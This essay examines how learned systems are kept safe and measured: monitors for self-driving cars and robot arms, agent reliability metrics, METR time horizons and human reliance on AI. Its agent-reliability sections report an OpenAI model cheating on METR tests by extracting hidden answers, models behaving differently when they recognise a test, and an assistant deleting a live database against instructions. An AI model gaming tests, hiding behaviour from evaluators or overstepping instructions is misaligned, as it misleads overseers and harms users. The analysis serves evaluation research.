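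Engineers could then change the AI quickly. According to the U.S. Air Force, they made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, in a programme that led to mock dogfights with crewed F-16s. In April 2026 an AI agent on the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept another jet 27 times in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) describes a parallel campaign to test stronger rules for keeping agents within limits set by the user. By July an AI agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human supervising, according to DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency.

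These flights are good evidence that a monitor can make it reasonable to fly an unproven controller. However, the X-62A has a trained pilot on board as a last resort, and a driverless taxi doesn't.

### Why a geofence is easy and a city street is hard

Bloomfield and Rushby classify monitored systems by whether the monitor uses machine learning. They call a system assuredly guarded if its monitor uses none, either to perceive its surroundings or to choose a response, because engineers can then assure the monitor by conventional methods. A system whose monitor depends on learned perception is unassuredly guarded, because the monitor may be checking the system's actions against a false picture of the world.

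A geofence, a boundary that a drone must stay inside, belongs to the first class. A conventional navigation system supplies the drone's position, a short calculation compares it with the boundary, and a conventional guidance system turns the drone back. The monitor does not need to recognise objects.

On a city street, the braking formula is as reliable as before, but its inputs are harder to obtain. The monitor has to detect that something is 26 metres ahead and determine whether it is solid and whether it will move into the car's path. If the monitor relies on the main system's perception, and that system misses a pedestrian, the monitor will calculate the stopping distance to whatever is behind the pedestrian. Sifakis makes a similar contrast between an automatic train shuttle, which receives the position and speed of its own cars as numbers, and a self-driving car, which has to interpret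 data from several kinds of sensor while the number of other road users around it changes unpredictably.

A partial solution is to give the monitor its own, cruder perception. A radar can detect an obstruction without identifying it, and many cars already have emergency braking that works this way. Uber had switched off such a system on its car in Tempe. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that hitting something straight ahead is only one of many hazards. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

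A monitor's crude perception also causes unnecessary stops. Suppose a learned system correctly identifies an object in the road as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The monitor detects only an obstruction, so it brakes hard. To avoid such stops, the learned system has to account for the monitor's reactions as well as the traffic, and may have to choose a worse manoeuvre.

Bloomfield and Rushby also consider the reply that a set of simple monitors might be enough, because accidents can develop in countless ways but in the last second there are only a few useful responses, mainly braking and swerving. They suggest giving each monitor a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a highway monitor might use cameras to look further ahead and respond by controlling speed. Another option is to change the task so that it doesn't need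 sophisticated perception, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own isolated track.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check whether the learned component's input resembles its training data. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. The simplest method is to raise an alarm when the component's confidence is low, but a network can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input. Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training examples, or how much several separately trained networks disagree about it.

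Bloomfield and Rushby are attracted to a method based on a theory of human perception. The system continually predicts what its sensors will report next and treats a large prediction error as a surprise. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears from a car's sensor data, a slower reasoning process might infer that an undetected white lorry is hiding it, and the car could change lanes as a precaution.

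Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign that an input is dangerous. A new advertisement on a bus is unfamiliar but harmless, while the network may mistake a pedestrian in a dark coat for a familiar stretch of dark road.

All these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Conformal prediction is a popular way to do this. Suppose a tester wants at most 5% of a robot's successful runs to set off a false alarm. The tester records the highest score in each of 99 successful runs, sorts them, and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest.

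This works because the next successful run brings the number of scores to 100. If it comes from the same conditions as the others, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, and it exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the top five. For n calibration scores and an error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The calculation doesn't depend on how good the score is, so the guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it and miss about 95% of failures. The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over all runs, so if a tenth of the runs take place at night, half of those could set off false alarms as long as none of the daytime runs did.

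Distribution shift removes even this guarantee. If the tester calibrates the monitor in a tidy laboratory and the robot then works in a cluttered kitchen, the new score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. Clutter might raise every score, so that most successful runs set off the alarm. Or the robot might fail in new ways that produce low scores and don't set off the alarm. The tester cannot tell from the calculation that the guarantee has lapsed, and people most need a monitor in conditions unlike the tests.

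### Monitors for robot arms

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, measured how much this matters for robot arms whose controllers turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They started from SAFE, a 2025 detector that reads the controller's internal numbers at each moment, estimates the risk that the task will fail, and compares this estimate with a conformal threshold that varies during the task. Their detector, SAFECAST, also uses runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions, both to train the risk estimate and to set the threshold.

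The table gives F1 scores for four combinations of controller and setting. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures the detector caught, and a perfect score is 1. One column shows the score for predicting that every run will fail.

| Controller and setting | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
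| π₀, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π₀-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE every time, but with π₀ on the real robot both did worse than always predicting failure. That comparison is somewhat unfair because about 58% of those runs failed and F1 doesn't count successful runs that a detector correctly lets continue, so always predicting failure scores well. The scores are also averages over nine alarm settings, some of which may be stricter than anyone would choose. Even so, a detector with an F1 of 0.54 is a weak basis for letting a robot work near people. Rajaprakash and colleagues don't assume that the altered runs are interchangeable with the original ones, so the extra data improve detection without restoring the guarantee.

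Both detectors need examples of failure, which are expensive to collect when a failure can break the robot. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* addresses this problem, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor, Sentinel, that needs only successful runs and a description of the task. Sentinel checks whether the robot's planned movements are consistent from one moment to the next, since a robot that alternates between two incompatible plans may hit something. It also shows video of the robot to a vision-language model and asks whether the task is progressing. This second check may catch a robot whose movements are consistent but wrong for the task, but it depends on another learned component.

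### Redundancy and shared failures

If one learned component is unreliable, designers can add another and have the car brake when either detects a person. Suppose each channel misses one person in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the chance that both miss the same person is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also defeats the other. The chance of a joint failure is then about

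1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

A 1% overlap therefore makes the pair 100 times worse than the first calculation suggests. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They took 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem, and ran each on the same million inputs. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the failures were independent, because programmers working apart had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

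Joint failures were still rare in the experiment, so redundancy may still be useful, but an assessor can't estimate the joint failure rate by simply multiplying the individual rates. Measuring the joint rate directly is hardly practical, because showing that it is below one in 100 million would take 300 million demands without a joint failure. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that nobody can feasibly validate full independence, although evidence can support modest confidence in it.

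Different neural networks are likely to share failures, because developers often use the same public data and adversarial examples for one network frequently fool another. Some situations are also hard for any system. In one San Francisco accident, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which dragged the person along the road. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such an event.

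The usual remedy is to make the channels different. *GURU* (2026) notes that diversity of design is the established defence in nuclear power, where a software fault affects every identical copy. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor, because duplicated learned components are open to the same faults. For example, fog that blinds a camera may not affect a radar.

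Diversity is also useful without proof of independence if it only has to reduce how often a stronger system must act. Nuclear plants typically have an ordinary control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a highly assured shutdown system. The safety case rests on the shutdown system, but shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, so the second system is worth having if it makes them rarer. Similarly, a car could have a second learned system that changes lanes early to avoid the cardboard box, so that the emergency brakes are rarely needed.

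### Less trust or better components

Engineers disagree about how to divide their effort between guarding learned components (the dependability perspective) and improving them (the trustworthiness perspective). Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour guarding, compare it with the older practice of guarding bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems. They complain that people who rely on the components themselves often fail to assess realistically how much harm is possible and how much confidence in the components is therefore needed.

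The case for improving the component is that a monitor without learned perception misses many hazards and responds late and roughly to the ones it detects. Better perception could reveal a danger earlier and allow a gentler response. Hobbs and colleagues say that monitors do not replace the need for some confidence in the controller, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats Simplex as a complement to testing and verification, which supply its thresholds and safety rules.

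The two approaches also work better together, because the monitor lowers the reliability that testing must show for the learned component. Suppose a learned controller gets a car into serious trouble once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor fails to rescue it one time in 1,000. The car will then crash about once in 10 million hours. Showing that rate by testing the whole car would take 30 million hours without a crash. Showing that the controller gets into serious trouble no more than once in 10,000 hours takes only 30,000 hours without such trouble.

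Multiplying the failure probabilities of the controller and the monitor is valid only if the monitor works as well when the controller fails as it does otherwise. This is plausible for a geofence, since a neural network's errors don't affect satellite navigation, but much less plausible when both parts depend on learned perception. Engineers should therefore use a conventional monitor for every hazard that conventional sensors can detect. For the remaining hazards, they have little choice but to improve the learned components and accept weaker assurance.

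Waymo's recalls show how much unsafe driving a simple monitor can miss. Its cars drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes without hitting anything, so a monitor that only prevented collisions would not have intervened. A monitor that enforced the traffic rules they broke would have to recognise a bus's stop arm or the layout of a construction zone, and nobody knows how to do that reliably without machine learning.

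## How is the reliability of software agents measured?

A self-driving car does one task, so its engineers can count failures per mile. Reliability is harder to measure for a software agent built on a language model, which may fix a bug, book a flight and answer a complaint on the same day. Its tasks are open-ended, so there is often no single right answer to check against. It also has no fixed operating domain, because users can ask for whatever they like, so testers can't draw a representative sample of its future tasks.

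An agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. Developers also replace their models every few months, often before outsiders have finished testing the old ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results from an American nonprofit that evaluates AI, says that measuring one model takes at least one to two weeks. In 2026 the page listed three recent models that had no result yet.

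### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Capability is what an agent can do, and reliability is how dependably it does it. Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p and its runs are independent. Over k runs,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success in every run = pᵏ

Researchers use pass@k for the probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of k runs, and pass^k for the probability that it succeeds in all k. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs is practically certain to succeed at least once in eight runs, but it has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight.

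The choice between the two measures can reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose Agent A has an 80% chance of completing any given task, while Agent B always completes the same 70% of tasks and never completes the rest.

| | One run | At least one of eight runs | All eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | Nearly 100% | 17% |
| Agent B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A programmer who can check results automatically should prefer A, because they can easily run it eight times and keep a version that works. A company that repeats the same jobs every night should probably prefer B, because it can find out which jobs B fails and give those to somebody else.

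Real agents fall between these extremes. On tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, so GPT-5 would score about 67% if one success per task were enough and 33% if every run had to succeed. If it had a 50% chance of success on every run, those scores would be 98% and 2%.

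### Four dimensions of reliability

An agent can be unreliable in ways that a success rate doesn't measure. Replit's programming assistant, for instance, deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton cite this case in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) and propose measuring reliability along several dimensions, as aviation and nuclear power do. They define twelve metrics under four headings.

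| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same | Low in all models |
| Robustness | How much performance drops when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request | Good for tool failures and new formats, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Better calibrated, but often no better at telling successes from failures |
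| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results | Fewer violations in recent models, most of them not severe |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. In GAIA, which had 165 tasks, a general assistant must browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, with refunds and changed bookings. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, renamed data fields, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

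Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The models tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness where the developer allowed it, but other sources of variation remain, such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is.

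The consistency of outcomes is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is now the share of a task's runs that succeeded. This equals 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if exactly half succeed. An agent that always fails also scores a perfect 1, so the number means little without the success rate beside it. Five runs per task also make the measure somewhat generous, since a fair coin would score 0.2 on average.

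Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which results to check. Discrimination measures whether the agent reports more confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed. Recent models are better calibrated on both τ-bench and GAIA. Their discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

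The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. A severe violation counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25, so one severe violation in 100 tasks gives the same score, 0.99, as four minor ones. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

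As models become more capable, some reliability problems will go away without separate work. An agent that succeeded in 99% of runs would have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96, whatever its pattern of failures. But the success rate doesn't measure how serious the remaining failures are, and they could range from a misspelt name to a deleted database. The study also used only one software setup for each set of tasks and relied on a language model to judge violations. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the study's low consistency figures may already be out of date.

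The safety results are the hardest to rely on. The τ-bench experiment used only 26 tasks, or 130 ordinary runs per model. By the failure-free formula, a model with no severe violations in 130 independent runs could still have one in every 43 runs, and repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome recent work on making AI more reliable but say it does not amount to assurance, because it sets no justified limit on how often failures occur.

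### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to do a large collection of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent can run.

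In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Someone who needs 99% reliability can hand over only much shorter tasks. METR's curve has roughly the form

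chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 27 hours and the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, which makes b about 0.86. The curve then gives these lengths.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

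If every horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take a little over two years to grow from eight minutes to 27 hours. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, but it doesn't publish a 99% figure. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If 1% of the tasks are impossible because of a mistake in their setup, no agent can complete more than 99% of them.

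The eight-minute figure is therefore only an illustration, and the shape of the curve is doubtful near that value. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is thus much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

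The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting errors in them might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for people who had tried a task and failed, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. So METR's measure is better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of what a particular agent can do, which is what a prospective user needs to know.

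The long horizons also apply only to work that a computer can mark. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work by giving agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a success rate of 41.3% for that model at its high-effort setting, and between 17.9% and 21.3% for three other models.

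This is a large improvement in 13 months. Even so, a client who accepted everything Fable 5.2 delivered would get substandard work on almost six projects in ten. The index measures capability rather than reliability, because a single success rate does not show whether the agent would do equally well on a second attempt at the same project.

### When tests stop resembling use

Any such score helps a user only if the test resembles the user's own work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that rankings of agents change with the tasks sampled, their mix of difficulty and the judge. Answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Dropping the faulty tasks raised accuracy and made the models look better calibrated, since a confident, correct agent looks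 overconfident when a faulty key marks its answer wrong.

Leaked answers are a more serious problem. Test questions and solutions end up on the web, where developers may collect them as training data and an agent with a browser can look them up during the test. An agent that can solve half of all new tasks but has seen the answers to 30% of the test will score 30% plus half of the remaining 70%, or 65%. It will also look more consistent than it is, because it tends to give a memorised answer the same way each time. METR keeps many of its tasks private for this reason, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating fresh variants of each task.

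Agents can also exploit the scoring. METR calls it cheating when a model scores points through a bug in the test environment or a strategy that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

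METR normally counts runs in which a model cheats as failures, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains. On that basis, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. If the same runs count as successes, the horizon exceeds 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Neither figure is quite right, because the first ignores the possibility that the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly and the second gives it credit for work it did not do.

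Skill at finding a test's secret answers is useless to a customer, because ordinary tasks usually have none, and it could do harm. A programming agent that has learned to satisfy the checker might delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. This helps only with the exploits they notice. METR adds that the wording of the test's instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

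A third problem arises when a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Invented company names or an unusually tidy set of files may reveal that a task is a test. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one of every 100 real tasks, recognises 90% of tests, and never breaks the rule when it recognises one. The testers will measure one violation in 1,000 tests. As with an incomplete simulator, more tests of the same kind will not correct the error.

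OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the text the model produces while working towards an answer. Testers can search this text for remarks about being tested or plans to exploit the scoring. Finding none is weaker evidence than finding some, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

### Measurements from real work

Developers can avoid much of this by measuring agents on work that somebody actually wants done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's researchers use coding agents. An automated classifier judged whether each agent had done what the researcher asked. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

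There is no test here for a model to recognise, but the figures have other weaknesses. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 60 out of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 20 are unclear, the published success rate will be 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and presumably avoid those they expect agents to get wrong.

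OpenAI published newer figures in November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models), a difference that a single reliability figure for "research" would hide.

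These results are well below what METR's horizon might suggest. The best public model METR has tested completes half of its 27-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of tasks about a tenth as long. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and use different definitions of success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success and estimated that the test-based ones were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. But Naam derived the test-based horizons from a general index of capabilities, and some of the requests that agents failed may have been impossible for anyone to complete.

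Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that rank highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

Developers also publish safety measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-5.6 that in programming tasks the model went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, for example by taking actions nobody had requested, although the rates were low. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unfavourable comparison. Outside evaluations are not entirely independent of developers. METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text of METR's summary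 on Claude Mythos 5.2.

A company considering an agent would probably learn most by testing it on the company's own past work. The company could run a sample of old tasks several times each, reword some of the requests, record the worst outcome as well as the average, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. The score it should require depends on how the output will be used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable where nobody does.

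## Do people rely on these systems when they should?

Someone reviewing an agent's work must be able to tell which results to reject. Trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can do, so that people rely on the system where it performs well and not where it performs poorly.

### What selective reliance is worth

Suppose that a system is right 90% of the time on four fifths of cases and 40% of the time on the rest, and that a person working alone is right 70% of the time on both groups.

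| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never rely on the system | 70% |
| Always rely on it | 80% |
| Rely on it only where it does well | 86% |

The extra six points come entirely from knowing where the system fails, and that knowledge has to be fairly good. Let s be the share of the system's weak cases that the person takes over, and f the share of its strong cases that the person takes over by mistake. Then

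accuracy = 80% + 6% × s − 16% × f

Someone who handles 80% of the weak cases themselves, but also 30% of the strong ones, is back at 80%, so the checking achieves nothing. Someone who handles a random half of all cases themselves gets 75%.

Researchers usually measure reliance by counting individual decisions. The 2026 paper *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Counts of overreliance can include errors that the person had no way to spot. Someone who follows the 86% policy, for example, still accepts wrong advice in 8% of all cases, and each one counts as overreliance.

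### Misuse and disuse

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation inappropriately, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that could help. They illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

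Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator can trust a system without relying on it, for example when there is no time to switch it on. They also describe three ways in which trust can fail to match what a system can do. Trust can be too high or too low overall, which is poor calibration in the narrow sense. It can have poor resolution, so that a large drop in the system's ability causes only a small drop in trust. It can also lack specificity, which means that the person does not distinguish between the system's functions or between situations. A user who knows only that the system in the example is right 80% of the time is correct about its average accuracy, but can't do better than 80%.

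*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a striking experiment on misuse. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey. Smoke then filled the hallway and an alarm went off. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in by. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it go into the wrong room and drive in circles.

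By the failure-free formula, 13 out of 13 is compatible with about a fifth of such people refusing to follow. Following may not have been a mistake either, since the robot was pointing to a real exit. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered, such as the volunteers being polite or knowing they were in no danger. The follow-up trials are harder to explain in these ways, because some people followed the robot even towards a dark room blocked by furniture, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes, so the time pressure may have mattered.

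### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but on average they did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

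| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so the third row probably describes more jobs now.

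Newer work gives conflicting answers on whether people rely too much or too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and whether a defendant would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people's own judgement, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time if it was correct, and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. People ended up with the right answer in roughly 52% of these disagreements. If they had always switched to the AI's answer, they would have been right in about 62%.

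Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people relied on AI even when its answers were wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let participants decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. When participants were paid for right answers and charged for wrong ones, those with AI got 17% right and those without it got 33%.

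A plausible explanation for the difference is that people stick too firmly to a judgement they have already made, but readily accept an answer when they have none of their own. The film experiments don't show how often this does harm in ordinary use, because Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions to make the AI fail, and stronger models answered many of them correctly.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose a method in which nobody has to work out whether to believe the AI. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

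### Confidence displays and explanations

A system can show how confident it is in each answer, but this helps only if the number differs between good and bad answers. In the example, a display that showed 90% for the strong cases and 40% for the weak ones would let people reach 86%. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, showing the AI's confidence did not significantly change the combined performance.

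Showing people explanations has not ensured that they rely on AI advice only when they should. An explanation is useful if it lets someone spot a mistake, but one that merely sounds reasonable can make wrong advice as persuasive as right advice. Explanations can also be wrong when the advice is right. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, such explanations led participants to adopt flawed reasoning, which still affected them after they stopped working with the AI. Some results are better, such as the gain reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024).

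Whether people rely on these systems when they should may depend partly on whether they find out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When people received both explanations and this feedback, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.30). When people received only explanations, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31).

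The positive figure comes from only 24 results, and the true effect could plausibly be zero. No experiment in the set varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. It still makes sense that feedback would help, because it lets people learn which explanations tend to accompany errors. But many jobs provide little feedback. A radiologist, for example, may wait months to learn whether a shadow was a tumour.

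### Telling people where the system fails

Developers can also give users the missing knowledge directly. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked each of 225 people either to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and a note giving the AI's accuracy on certain kinds of case where it did badly. The table, which uses figures from Vaccaro and colleagues, covers the two tasks in which the notes seemed to help.

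| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The reviewers would have done better to copy the AI every time. On birds, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The notes explain only part of that gain, because people who had them did not do significantly better overall than people who saw only the AI's answers. Each group had only 25 members, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The notes helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker, which the AI identified correctly only one time in five. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people without AI, but people who also had the notes did not.

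The notes in the bird task did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI. In a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, feedback about a system's performance raised people's stated trust, but their behaviour did not match it. A company that evaluated warnings by asking users how much they trusted its product would have missed the notes' benefit, and might have reported a benefit in the 2003 experiment that did not exist.

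Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this kind of training. Their program looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI wrongly, and a language model describes each group. Teaching people these descriptions raised their accuracy by 5.2% when they looked for traffic lights in noisy images. It had no effect when they answered multiple-choice questions, perhaps because the subject of a question is a poor guide to whether a language model will answer it correctly. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, also found a benefit in work where conditions keep changing.

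Training people on a system's known failures seems the most promising of these methods, because selective reliance requires knowing where the system fails. But this training covers only failures that somebody has found, and a new version of the system may fail in other cases.

### Machines that assess their own competence

Ideally, the system itself would warn its user. Israelsen and Ahmed (2017), in *Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …*, survey what they call algorithmic assurances, the parts of a system that designers program specifically to calibrate a user's trust. Some change how the system works, for example by making a planner choose only routes its operator can follow. Others only add information. A delivery drone might report before take-off that it has a 60% chance of reaching the roof because the wind is stronger than in its tests. The operator could then wait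 or choose another drone.

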